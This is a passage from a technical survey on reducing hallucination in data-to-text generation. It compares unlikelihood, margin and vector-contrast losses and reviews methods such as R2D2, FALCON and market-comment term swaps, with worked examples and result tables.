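Most contrastive training keeps the cross-entropy loss on the positive example and adds a second loss for the negative one. There are three common forms.

**Unlikelihood** penalises the probability of each token in a set $C$ of unwanted tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - P(c \mid y_{<t}, x)\bigr)$$

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced unlikelihood training to stop models from repeating themselves, so the unwanted tokens were words that had already appeared. For faithfulness, $C$ would contain "amoxicillin" instead. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.30, the loss is $-\log 0.70 \approx 0.36$. At a probability of 0.05, the loss is $-\log 0.95 \approx 0.05$. The penalty is largest for the mistakes the model is most likely to make.

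**Margin ranking** requires the correct word to beat the wrong one by a set amount $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \delta - [\log P(y^+) - \log P(y^-)]\bigr)$$

With $\delta = 1$, the loss is zero and the pair has no effect on training once "antibiotics" is about 2.7 times as probable as "amoxicillin". At probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, it is only 1.8 times as probable, and the loss is 0.39. The formula also works for whole sentences. The words before the swap have the same probability in both sentences, so they cancel out, leaving only the swapped word and the words after it.

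**Softmax contrast** is the rewritten cross-entropy loss with the sum limited to the chosen negatives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{c \in C} \exp\bigl(\phi(c) - \phi(y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

For the same two probabilities, it is $\log(1 + 0.30/0.55) \approx 0.44$. Other methods apply the same formula to whole texts, replacing token scores with the similarity between the model's internal representations of two texts.

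The losses differ in what they do to words other than these two. The table shows the direction and relative size of the change in each token's score after one gradient step, assuming that "an" has a probability of 0.05 and that each added loss has a weight of 1:

| Loss | "antibiotics" | "amoxicillin" | "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | +0.45 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| With unlikelihood | +0.69 | −0.60 | −0.03 |
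| With margin ranking ($\delta = 1$) | +1.45 | −1.30 | −0.05 |
| With softmax contrast | +0.80 | −0.65 | −0.05 |

All three push "amoxicillin" down at least twice as hard as cross-entropy does. But unlikelihood also pushes "an" down less, because the probability it takes from "amoxicillin" is redistributed to other tokens. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the unlikelihood loss, the gradient derived by Welleck and colleagues implies that unrelated tokens start to gain probability once the unwanted token's probability exceeds $1/(1+\alpha)$, which is 0.5 when $\alpha = 1$. "Penicillin" might be one of the tokens that gain, though the record doesn't support it either. Jiang and colleagues consider this a flaw of unlikelihood and designed their softmax contrast to leave unrelated tokens alone.

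Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, trained recurrent language models on Wikipedia sentences and on copies with one wrong verb form or pronoun, such as "are" for "is". Token-level margin ranking worked best, ahead of unlikelihood and sentence-level margin ranking. They gave unlikelihood a weight of 1,000, so unrelated tokens would have begun to gain once the wrong word's probability passed about 0.001. Grammar is an easier case than faithfulness because a verb usually has only one wrong form, while a record that lists only "antibiotics" leaves dozens of drugs that a model could wrongly name.

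### What makes a negative example useful

A useful negative is a mistake that the model might make. Hamdan and Yuret compared three kinds of wrong answer to the science questions: a wrong option for the same question, an answer to a different science question, and a phrase from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano". They trained one copy of the model on correct answers and another on wrong ones, then chose the option with the largest difference between the two log-probabilities.

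Training on correct answers raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. Adding the second copy raised it to 81% when the wrong answers were options from the same question, but only to about 70% when they were unrelated phrases. Most of the improvement came early, when increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points.

These gains may not carry over to writing text, because the method only ranks given options and can't easily generate a sentence. The second copy may also have learned what invented exam answers look like, which would help on the test but not with a patient record.

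In *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in a system that does write text. They replaced phrases in true statements with phrases from confusing passages or from the model's own errors, and applied an unlikelihood loss to the inserted words. On familiar topics, the overlap between the system's replies and the relevant facts rose from 19.1 without this loss to 22.3 with it. Randomly chosen negatives raised it to 20.8, about half the gain.

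A negative example can fail in three ways:

- **It is too easy.** A model might give "is given a bicycle" a probability of 0.0001. The unlikelihood loss is then also about 0.0001, and training changes almost nothing.
- **It is too close to the correct text.** "Is given an antibiotic" means nearly the same as the reference, so penalising it teaches the model to avoid a faithful wording.
- **It is true by accident.** Suppose the reference says that the patient is over 40, and a program changes the number to 30. The meaning is different, but a patient of 45 is also over 30.

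A more plausible negative is less likely to be too easy, but more likely to be supported by the data.

The loss also works poorly when a negative shares too many words with the correct text. *Don't Say That!* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019), a paper on dialogue, took contradictory replies from an existing dataset and applied unlikelihood to every word in them. Doing this to the amoxicillin sentence would also lower the probability of the correct words "45", "male" and "pneumonia". A negative that differs by one word needs a penalty on that word alone, or a loss in which the shared words cancel out.

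### Swapping "gain" and "drop" in market comments

*Learning with Contrastive Examples for Data-to-Text Generation* (Uehara, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2020) tested these ideas on short Japanese comments about the Nikkei, the main index of the Tokyo stock market. The input was a series of recent values for the Nikkei, other indices and exchange rates. The existing encoder-decoder model wrote fluently but sometimes reported a gain when the market had dropped. It could not copy the correct word from its input, which contained only numbers.

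The researchers picked the eight most frequent terms for price movements. Four of them relate a movement to the previous one. A "continual rise" follows a rise, a "rebound" follows a fall, a "continual fall" follows a fall, and a "turn down" follows a rise. To make an incorrect sentence, a rule replaced any of these four terms with one of the other three. Other rules swapped "gain" with "loss" and "high" with "low". The Japanese terms don't change their form, so the altered sentences were nearly always grammatical. At least one of the eight terms appeared in 77% of the 16,276 training sentences.

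Uehara and colleagues compared three additions to cross-entropy: unlikelihood, a sentence-level margin and a token-level margin. They counted an error when the reference contained one of the eight terms and the output contained one of its replacements. They also checked how often the model gave the reference a higher probability than every altered version of it. These are averages over three runs, with settings chosen for a low error rate:

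| Training | Error rate | Reference ranked first | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 7.69% | 90.04% | 26.01 |
| With unlikelihood | 6.16% | 92.51% | 25.54 |
| With sentence-level margin | 7.15% | 89.45% | 25.37 |
| With token-level margin | 6.08% | 91.74% | 25.90 |

All three reductions in the error rate were statistically significant. The token-level margin removed about a fifth of the errors with almost no change in BLEU. The sentence-level margin was less reliable. When the researchers chose its settings to include as many of the reference's terms as possible, its error rate rose to 8.69%, higher than without negative examples.

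The choice of swaps mattered as much as the choice of loss. A "continual rise" and a "rebound" both mean that prices went up, so confusing them is a subtler error than confusing a rise with a fall. Uehara and colleagues trained separate models on each kind of swap:

| Swaps used | Unlikelihood | Sentence-level margin | Token-level margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.16% | 7.15% | 6.08% |
| Opposite direction only | 7.22% | 7.14% | 7.77% |
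| Same direction only | 5.99% | 6.95% | 5.37% |

Negatives made by swapping a term for another with the same direction gave the lowest error rate with every loss, lower than using all the swaps. This may be because they most resembled the original model's own mistakes. Of the 437 errors listed, 215 confused two terms for the same direction. There are only four kinds of such confusion, so each accounted for 54 errors on average, compared with 20 for each of the other kinds.

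A finance expert then compared outputs from the model trained with the token-level margin and the original model. In 40 cases where the two had used different movement terms, the expert preferred the new model 32 times and the original 5 times. In a random sample of 100 cases, the expert preferred the new model 19 times and the original 18 times. The training had improved the choice of movement terms, but it changed them in too few comments to make a visible difference overall.

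Both models still wrote that US stocks had fallen when they had risen. The US and Tokyo markets usually move together, so a fall in the US would plausibly explain a fall in Tokyo. This is the same kind of mistake as "amoxicillin". The training did little to prevent it because the rules mostly affected the opening statement about the Nikkei, not the explanation after it.

### R2D2: swapping names in any table

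A list of eight terms works for market comments but not for Wikipedia tables, which can cover any topic. Nan and colleagues therefore built negatives by replacing names. Their training method, R2D2, uses a named-entity recogniser to find the names in a reference, then picks one to replace. It favours names near the end of the sentence, where the model has more context for judging whether the name fits.

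The replacement name comes from either the table or a language model. In the reference sentence for the table of Assyrian kings, Sargon is the father and predecessor of Puzur-Ashur II. The column method replaces "Puzur-Ashur II" with another name from the same column, which gives "predecessor of Erishum I". The model method gives a fine-tuned T5 the sentence up to the name being replaced, samples a continuation and uses the name in it, in this case "Sargon II".

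The two methods produce different kinds of error. Suppose the patient table had a second row, for a woman with an inhaler, and the recogniser could identify treatments. The column method could generate "inhaler" as the treatment for the man with pneumonia, but not "amoxicillin", because no cell contains that word. The model method could generate "amoxicillin" because the model assigns it a high probability.

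From the 7,325 training examples in FeTaQA, Nan and colleagues could make about 239,000 negatives with the column method, or 33 per example, but only about 25,000 with the model method.

**The combined loss.** R2D2 trains the model to do two things at once. As a generator, it learns to write the reference and to avoid the replaced names. For a negative sentence $\bar{y}$ in which the tokens at positions $C$ are replacements, the generation loss is in essence

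$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(\bar{y}) = -\sum_{t \in C} \log\bigl(1 - P(\bar{y}_t \mid \bar{y}_{<t}, x)\bigr) - \sum_{t \notin C} \log P(\bar{y}_t \mid \bar{y}_{<t}, x)$$

Only the replaced name gets a penalty, so the correct words around it keep their probability.

The model also learns to detect replacements. In the token-level version, a small extra layer reads the decoder's internal state at each position and outputs a probability $d_t$ that the token is a replacement. With $l_t = 1$ for replaced tokens and 0 for original ones, the loss is

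$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}} = -\sum_{t} \bigl[\, l_t \log d_t + (1 - l_t) \log(1 - d_t) \,\bigr]$$

In one motor-racing reference, Damon Hill completed 53 more laps than Michael Schumacher. If the negative has "Jean Alesi" in place of "Michael Schumacher", the correct labels are 1 for the two words of the new name and 0 for everything before it. The sentence-level version classifies the sentence only once, at the end.

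For a reference $y$ with $N$ negatives $\bar{y}_1, \dots, \bar{y}_N$, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R2D2}} = \frac{1}{N+1}\Bigl[\lambda\Bigl(\mathcal{L}(y) + \sum_{j} \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(\bar{y}_j)\Bigr) + (1-\lambda)\Bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}(y) + \sum_{j} \mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}(\bar{y}_j)\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y)$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance between writing and detecting. Nan and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and found 0.5 best. They applied this loss to a T5-base model after 15 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning.

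**Which parts help.** Nan and colleagues conclude that the best results need both unlikelihood and detection. Their own figures for FeTaQA suggest that unlikelihood does nearly all the work. They trained each version with column swaps and 1, 3, 5, 10 or all available negatives per reference. Averaging over those five settings gives:

| Added to cross-entropy | Mean NLI-Acc on FeTaQA |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.8 |
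| Token-level detection | 75.0 |
| Sentence-level detection | 75.2 |
| Unlikelihood | 77.0 |
| Unlikelihood and sentence-level detection | 77.1 |
| Unlikelihood and token-level detection | 77.3 |

Detection alone barely improves on ordinary training, probably because the detection layer does not directly influence which word the decoder chooses. It can help only by changing the internal states that both tasks share, whereas unlikelihood training directly lowers the probability of the wrong name.

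Nan and colleagues report that three to five negatives per reference worked best in most cases, but the evidence for an upper limit is weak. Across the versions with unlikelihood, mean NLI-Acc was 75.8 with one negative, 77.4 with either three or five, 77.1 with ten and 78.0 with all of them. One negative seems too few, but the differences beyond three are small enough to be noise. Using all of them means processing more than 30 altered sentences for every FeTaQA reference.

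Column swaps generally gave better results than the model's own continuations. This is surprising, since a model's own mistakes should be the most relevant negatives. One possible explanation is that nobody checked the names the model proposed, so training may have penalised some that were acceptable alternatives to the original.

**Human ratings.** The three people who rated the ordinary fine-tuned T5 also rated R2D2 on the same 200 inputs per dataset:

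| Dataset | Faithful, ordinary | Faithful, R2D2 | NLI-Acc, ordinary | NLI-Acc, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeTaQA | 61.3% | 68.7% | 74.8% | 77.9% |
| ToTTo | 81.0% | 83.2% | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| LogicNLG | 40.7% | 41.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% |

The gain on FeTaQA is the only large one. The share of answers that covered everything in the reference also rose, from 54.8% to 61.8%, so the gain didn't come from writing less. With only 200 outputs, the difference would have a standard error of about 5 points if the two sets of outputs were independent, so a gain of 7 points could be partly luck. Both systems answered the same questions, so the actual standard error is probably smaller.

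Some of the FeTaQA gain may also reflect better selection of facts. The raters rejected answers with unnecessary information, and training on sentences that swap one king for another helps the model learn to choose the right row. On LogicNLG, the method received only 3 more favourable ratings out of 600, which is too small a difference to count as an improvement.

### Why the swaps failed on LogicNLG

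LogicNLG sentences often make comparisons, and a comparison can stay true after a swap. Nan and colleagues give the example of a table of figure skating results from the 1964 Winter Olympics. Sjoukje Dijkstra came first, Regine Heitzer second and Petra Burka third, and the table continues to 30th place. Given the sentence "Regine Heitzer outranked Petra Burka", the column method would replace "Petra Burka" with another skater and treat the result as false. But Heitzer outranked everyone except Dijkstra, so 27 of the 28 possible replacements would also produce a true sentence.

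Training on these "negatives" lowers the probability of true statements and teaches the detector to label them as false. More specific sentences avoid this problem. For example, if a sentence states that Heitzer outranked the Canadian skater Petra Burka and gives the difference in points, swapping in another name will almost certainly make it false. Sentences in FeTaQA and ToTTo tend to be this specific, which may be why the method worked better on those datasets.

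On LogicNLG, the training still reduced the share of generated entities that were in neither the table nor the reference from 11.4% to 5.8%, but the proportion of faithful sentences hardly changed. The model had learned to choose names from the table but not to make true statements about them. SP-Acc, the metric that translates each sentence into a program, rose from 46.0 to 50.8, which would have looked like a clear success to anyone relying on that metric.

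One remedy is to check each negative before training on it. In the skating example, a short program could look up the two ranks and discard any swap that leaves the sentence true. Nan and colleagues suggest altering whole facts instead of single names, but this needs a reliable way to extract facts from text in any domain, which they did not have.

### Errors that name swaps don't cover

Swapping entity names never produces a sentence with the right names but the wrong relation. If a model writes that Sargon was Ikunum's father when he was Ikunum's son, the wrong word is "father", and training on entity swaps never penalizes that word.

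Nan and colleagues suspect that errors of this kind account for much of the remaining unfaithfulness on ToTTo, where raters still found about 17% of R2D2's outputs unfaithful. This fits what Priyanka and colleagues found in a fine-tuned T5-large, where many of the errors were wrong relations or altered names and values. Entity swaps address only some of those errors.

Uehara and colleagues swapped market terms such as "rebound" and "turn down", which are much closer to relations than to names because they describe what happened to the index. Their approach could cover such errors because their one small domain has a short list of important words. R2D2 works on any table with names in it, so it can't rely on such a list.

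Some evidence suggests that negatives can help with errors they don't contain. When Noji and Takamura withheld negatives for certain verbs or sentence structures, accuracy on those verbs or structures did not drop much, as long as the training included similar negatives. But these cases all involved one grammatical rule. Choosing "son" over "father" requires the model to read the table's relations correctly, and training with names may not teach that.

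### Negatives from real mistakes

Another approach is to label the mistakes that models make on their own. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, argue that artificial errors miss many of the mistakes language models make, and that the mix of errors varies between domains. They collected 111,897 summaries of news articles and conversations, written by four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported words, then trained on summaries with and without errors, applying the unlikelihood loss only to the marked words.

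When Llama 3.1 8B summarized conversations, GPT-4o rated the summaries' consistency at 4.58 after training on faithful summaries alone and 4.75 after unlikelihood training. GPT-4o had also marked the errors, so the increase could partly reflect a fit to GPT-4o's judgments. But AlignScore, a separate measure of factual consistency, also rose, from 0.900 to 0.918.

Huang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss, gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of cross-entropy for the marked words. It helped slightly when these words had a weight of 0.01, but at higher weights the model eventually lost the ability to write coherent text. Unlikelihood still improved the ratings at a weight of 0.7.

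One explanation, from the formulas, is that the two methods lower a marked word's score with different strengths. If the word has probability $p$, gradient ascent pushes its score down with strength $1 - p$, and unlikelihood with strength $p$. Once "amoxicillin" has fallen to a probability of 0.001, unlikelihood has almost no further effect, but gradient ascent still pushes at nearly full strength and keeps distorting the model.

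Huang and colleagues did not train a model on swaps for comparison, so their experiment doesn't establish that real mistakes make better negatives than artificial ones. It also used prose documents instead of tables. The labels can also be wrong. When Kasner and colleagues tested language models on marking errors in data-to-text outputs, experts judged only about half of the models' error annotations to be fully correct. A wrong label, like a swap that happens to be true, trains the model to avoid something the data support.

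Language models can also write negatives. For questions about several tables, *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) describes prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn a correct line of reasoning into a plausible but flawed one that leads to a wrong answer. Such prompts could ask for errors that swapping names can't produce, such as reversed relations or wrong calculations. The correct reasoning came from a different model, GPT-4o, and results were better than when one model wrote both. However, a model trained on such pairs might learn to recognise each model's writing style instead of the error. Minimal edits to the correct text avoid that problem because everything except the error stays the same.

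## Separating faithful and unfaithful text inside the model

Unlikelihood and margin losses usually act on the probabilities of words. Other contrastive methods act on the vectors that the network computes before it turns them into probabilities. They train the model to give a record a vector similar to that of a faithful description and dissimilar to that of a mismatched one. This should help if the decoder also assigns different probabilities to descriptions that it represents differently, which is not guaranteed.

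### Pulling pairs together and pushing them apart

An encoder-decoder computes one vector for each input token and one for each output token. To compare a whole record with a whole sentence, most methods average each set into a single vector, $z_x$ for the data and $z_y$ for the text. Cosine similarity then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, from 1 (the same) to −1 (opposite). The usual loss is a softmax over these similarities:

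$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_x, z_y)/\tau)}{\exp(\cos(z_x, z_y)/\tau) + \sum_{y' \in N} \exp(\cos(z_x, z_{y'})/\tau)}$$

Here $y$ is the matching text, $N$ is a set of negatives, and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. With a low temperature, the negatives closest to the record dominate the loss. The table gives invented similarities for the patient record, with $\tau = 0.1$:

| Text | Cosine with the record | $\exp(\cos/\tau)$ |
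|---|---|---|
| Summary ending in "antibiotics" | 0.80 | 2,981 |
| Summary ending in "amoxicillin" | 0.78 | 2,441 |
| Summary of a migraine patient | 0.30 | 20 |
| Description of a restaurant | 0.00 | 1 |

If the only negatives are the migraine summary and the restaurant, the loss is 0.007 and training barely changes the model. Adding the amoxicillin summary raises the loss to 0.60.

The simplest negatives to obtain are the other texts in the same training batch, but they are usually easy to distinguish from the reference. In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2020) found that a pretrained model could tell many such pairs apart before any contrastive training. They instead created a negative by shifting the reference's vectors slightly in the direction that makes the reference least probable. But no sentence corresponds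 to the shifted vectors, so nobody can check whether they represent an error or a harmless rewording.

*CoNT* (An, Feng and colleagues, 2022) took negatives from the model's own beam search instead. It ranked the candidates by a score such as BLEU against the reference, then trained the model to place higher-ranked candidates' vectors closer to the input's vector than lower-ranked ones, by a margin that grew with the difference in rank. On WikiBio, a small T5 scored 46.0 BLEU with ordinary training, 46.5 with other texts from the batch as negatives and 47.2 with the full method. On the ToTTo development set, T5-base's PARENT score rose from 57.1 to 59.4.

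These gains at least partly reflect closer resemblance to the reference. BLEU scores the amoxicillin sentence far above a faithful summary in different words, so ranking by BLEU would train the model to place the sentence with the wrong drug closer to the record than the faithful one. On WikiBio, it would also favour candidates that repeat the references' unsupported facts.

### Whether the separation changes what the decoder writes

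The decoder scores each possible next word from its internal state at that position, so changing the state can change the word. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) had relied on a similar connection in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints*, where they added a loss on the similarity between the vectors of a table and its text.

A loss that pushes the two averages apart, however, acts mainly on a state that comes after the mistake. A decoder's state at each position depends on the input and the words before that position, so the states for the two patient summaries are identical up to and including the one used to predict the drug. They differ only once "antibiotics" or "amoxicillin" is part of the text, when only the end of the sentence is left to generate. The loss can still affect the choice of drug, because the same weights compute every state,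 but only indirectly. Many methods also pass the states through an extra layer before averaging them, and that layer can learn to exaggerate a small difference while the decoder itself barely changes.

A model can separate faithful from unfaithful text internally and still write the unfaithful version. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, had Llama 2 13B describe restaurants from E2E and asked annotators to mark the hallucinations. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal states as input, to predict the marks. They chose sampling settings to produce a mix of good and bad outputs, and 54% of the descriptions contained a hallucination. The best probe detected these descriptions with an $F_1$ of 0.90, compared with 0.79 for an expert annotator and 0.71 for random guessing tuned to maximize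 $F_1$.

When the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 read the 13B model's text, probes worked about equally well on their states. The signal therefore doesn't require that the probed model made the error itself, and some of it may arise only after a model reads the wrong words.

CH-Wang and colleagues made the artificial errors in this experiment by removing or changing restaurant attributes while leaving the description alone. A probe trained on these examples scored 0.99 on similar ones but only 0.71 on real hallucinations, no better than the random-guess baseline. A contrastive loss could likewise learn to separate artificial errors from faithful text almost perfectly but do little to separate the errors the model actually makes.

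A probe only reads the vectors, so these results don't show what happens when training changes them. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, treats the effect of changing a feature as a stronger claim than its power to predict, and one that needs its own test. Two experiments outside data-to-text generation provide such tests:

- *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a single internal feature linked to invented numbers. Setting it to a high value made the model leave an age or time unspecified, while suppressing it brought the invented numbers back.
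- In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), copying internal states between a correct and a hallucinated answer to the same prompt corrupted the correct answer in 87.5% of cases, but repaired the hallucinated one in only 33.3%.

Internal changes can thus reach the output, although repairing an answer seems harder than spoiling it.

An and colleagues used machine translation to measure how far training on vectors changes what a decoder writes. Their method chooses an output by combining its probability with its similarity to the input. When they left out the similarity and used ordinary beam search, a T5-small model translating from Romanian kept 2.3 of its 2.7-point gain in BLEU, while a small model translating from German kept only 0.5 of 1.4 points. Training on vectors can therefore change the decoder's output, but in the German case most of the benefit came from using similarity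 to choose among candidates.

### FALCON: altered queries and altered answers

*FALCON* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applied vector contrast to CoSQL's descriptions of database queries and their results. In one example, the query sorts teachers by age and returns the youngest, but a fine-tuned T5 describes the result as the oldest teacher.

The patient record can illustrate the method. Suppose a query asks for the treatment of patients with `age > 40`, the result is "antibiotics", and the correct answer is "Patients older than 40 receive antibiotics." Fang and colleagues create negatives from both sides of such a pair:

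| What changes | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Swap a comparison operator | `age > 40` becomes `age < 40` |
| Query | Swap an aggregate function | `MAX` becomes `MIN` |
| Query | Swap a set operator | `UNION` becomes `EXCEPT` |
| Query | Reverse the sort order | `DESC` becomes `ASC` |
| Query | Swap a column or table name | `salary` becomes `age` |
| Answer | Use an antonym | "older" becomes "younger" |
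| Answer | Swap an aggregate word | "average" becomes "maximum" |
| Answer | Swap a phrase from the query or result | "antibiotics" becomes "pneumonia" |

These rules produce errors of logic, unlike the name swaps in R2D2. But some of the altered answers are too easy to detect. One reads "The average storm for all storms is 11.0629 million USD", which a model could reject as odd English without looking at the query.

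**The consistency score.** The encoder's states for the query and result, and the decoder's states for the answer, each pass through an extra layer. Averaging them gives the vectors $h_x$ and $h_y$. The model joins the two end to end and computes a score between 0 and 1:

$$c(x, y) = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot [h_x; h_y] + b\bigr)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\tilde{x}$ for an altered query and $\tilde{y}$ for an altered answer, the two margin losses are

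$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\bigl(0,\; \delta - c(x, y) + c(\tilde{x}, y)\bigr) \qquad \mathcal{L}_t = \max\bigl(0,\; \delta - c(x, y) + c(x, \tilde{y})\bigr)$$

The margin $\delta$ is 0.6, so if the correct pair scores 0.9, an altered pair contributes to the loss until its score falls to 0.3. The total loss is cross-entropy plus $5(\mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_t)$. When Fang and colleagues increased the weight or the margin, results improved at first and then got worse, perhaps because the model fitted the references less well.

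The formula for altered queries doesn't directly test whether an answer fits a query. Multiplying the joined vector by $w$ is the same as adding one number for the query to another for the answer. The answer's vector is the same in both scores in $\mathcal{L}_s$, so which score is higher depends only on the query and its result. Suppose the original query has `age > 40` and the altered one has `age < 40` in one training example, and the reverse in another. Unless the results differ, no choice of $w$ can rank the original higher in both examples. The loss can still train the encoder to represent the operators differently.

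**Results.** Three computer science students rated 100 answers per system without knowing which system had written them. An answer scored 0 for no factual errors, 1 for one and 2 for more than one, so lower is better. Two other scores were automatic. For the logical score, a parser translated each answer back into a query and checked whether it matched the original query. For the consistency score in the table, a separate classifier rated how well the answer fit the input.

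| Model | Human error score | Logical score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWriter | 1.32 | 28.70 | 55.04 |
| GraphWriter with FALCON | 0.98 | 30.48 | 55.26 |
| GTN | 0.84 | 35.46 | 66.49 |
| GTN with FALCON | 0.65 | 37.19 | 67.81 |
| T5-small | 0.52 | 53.79 | 85.46 |
| T5-small with FALCON | 0.27 | 54.32 | 85.58 |

GraphWriter and GTN encode the query as a graph. The students rated T5's answers as having about half as many errors, while the automatic scores barely changed. A fall of 0.25 per answer would total about 270 points over the 1,074 development examples. The rise in the consistency score is equivalent to the classifier accepting one or two more of those answers.

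The human ratings are more direct evidence, and a difference this large in 100 answers is probably more than chance. But Fang and colleagues trained the classifier on the same kinds of altered examples as the model, so it should have detected an improvement if contrastive training had removed many such errors. Both automatic scores correlated well with the human ratings (about −0.7), but that could reflect the wide gap between GraphWriter and T5 more than sensitivity to small improvements. The logical score also has a low ceiling, since the parser recovers the right query from only 61.7% of the human-written answers.

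The ablation for T5 tests the parts separately:

| Version | Logical score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.79 | 85.46 |
| Contrast with altered queries | 54.03 | 85.61 |
| Contrast with altered answers | 53.91 | 85.27 |
| Contrast with both | 54.12 | 85.46 |
| Ordinary training, new decoding step | 54.23 | 85.55 |
| Contrast with both, new decoding step | 54.32 | 85.58 |

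Fang and colleagues write that contrastive training improves every automatic metric, but it leaves the consistency score unchanged, and training on altered answers alone lowers that score. The decoding step gives most of the small gain in the logical score without contrastive training. Since nobody rated the separate versions by hand, it is unclear which part produced the improvement the students saw. All the automatic scores come from the development set, because CoSQL's test set is not public, and each is an average of the best results from three runs.

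### The decoding step in FALCON

At each position, the decoding step compares the model's predictions for the original query and an altered one. It then raises the probability of words that depend on the original. The published formula for a word $w$ is

$$r(w) = \frac{\exp p(w \mid x)}{\exp p(w \mid x) + \exp p(w \mid \tilde{x})}$$

leaving out the words already written. If $r(w)$ is at least 0.8, the method multiplies the word's probability by $1 + 0.2\,r(w)$.

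This can't be what the program does. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so the ratio is highest when $p(w \mid x) = 1$ and $p(w \mid \tilde{x}) = 0$, and then it is $e/(e+1) \approx 0.731$. No word could reach the threshold of 0.8, and the step would never change anything, yet the ablation shows that it does. The most natural correction is to use log-probabilities inside the exponentials, which turns the ratio into

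$$r(w) = \frac{p(w \mid x)}{p(w \mid x) + p(w \mid \tilde{x})}$$

A word then qualifies if it is at least four times as probable with the original query as with the altered one. The exponentials may instead contain the scores before the softmax, in which case the original score would have to be higher by at least $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

Suppose the model is about to write "older" or "younger" for the query `age > 40`, with these invented probabilities:

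| Word | Original query | Altered query (`age < 40`) | $r(w)$ | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "older" | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.495 |
| "younger" | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

With the corrected ratio, the step changes the output from "younger" to "older". But it can correct only near-ties, because the boost is never more than a factor of 1.2. If "older" had started at 0.35 and "younger" at 0.50, "older" would have reached at most 0.42, and greedy decoding would still have chosen the wrong word.

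The decoding step also covers fewer errors than the training does, because Fang and colleagues alter only set operators, comparison operators and aggregate functions during decoding. Mistaking the youngest teacher for the oldest is an error about sort order, so this step would not directly address it. In one of their examples, T5 describes a player with the lowest earnings as having the highest, and the full method gets it right. If the sort order was the only part of the query that could be altered, that correction came from the training.

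### Descriptions of other houses as negatives

FALCON assumes that the references are correct. Hashem and colleagues wanted a method for datasets whose references are often wrong, such as House and GenWiki. Their inspirations included *CLIFF* (2021), which used contrastive training to make summaries more faithful. They fine-tuned JointGT, an encoder-decoder with extra components for graph structure, and added a loss on the decoder's vectors.

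The positive examples are paraphrases of the reference, which a program produces by translating it into German and back. The negatives are four texts that belong to other graphs. On House, a text qualifies only if its house differs from the original in all six main features: location, address, property type, and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and parking spaces. Let $h$ be the vector of the reference, $h_j$ that of a paraphrase in the set $P$, and $h_k$ that of a negative in $N$. The loss for one reference is

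$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\sum_{j \in P} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(h, h_j))}{\sum_{k \in N} \exp(\cos(h, h_k))} = \sum_{j \in P} \Bigl[-\cos(h, h_j) + \log \sum_{k \in N} \exp(\cos(h, h_k))\Bigr]$$

The loss leaves the positive out of the denominator, so it pulls the paraphrase towards the reference with the same strength however close they already are. It also has no temperature, so it spreads the push almost evenly over the negatives. If one negative has a similarity of 0.9 and the other three have 0.1, the closest gets only about twice the weight of each of the others. With a temperature of 0.05, it would get nearly all the weight.

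**The control token.** Hashem and colleagues use BARTScore to label each reference as low, medium or high hallucination, and they give the model this label as an extra input token. The cross-entropy loss then trains $P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, G, H)$, where $G$ is the graph and $H$ the token. This lets the model learn from noisy references without treating them all alike. For generation, the token is set to "low". But the three groups are about equal in size, so "low" only means that a reference is in the best-scoring third, and on House even these references could contain many unsupported claims.

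| Version | House: FactCC | House: BLEU | GenWiki: FactCC | GenWiki: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 48.5 | – | 53.8 | – |
| JointGT | 49.5 | 3.6 | 79.9 | 37.9 |
| With control token | 53.0 | 2.9 | 82.0 | 37.0 |
| With contrast | 63.0 | 2.6 | 81.5 | 35.2 |
| With both | 63.6 | 2.5 | 82.9 | 37.5 |

On House, contrast raised FactCC by 13.5 points, and adding the control token raised it by only another 0.6. On GenWiki, together they raised it by 3 points, and the control token alone helped slightly more than contrast alone. With contrast alone, BARTScore on GenWiki was slightly worse than JointGT's, at −2.309 compared with −2.299.

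### What another house can teach

Hashem and colleagues justify their negatives by assuming that a noisy reference is still more faithful to its own graph than a random text. This assumption is almost certainly true, but learning to separate the two may not remove unsupported content.

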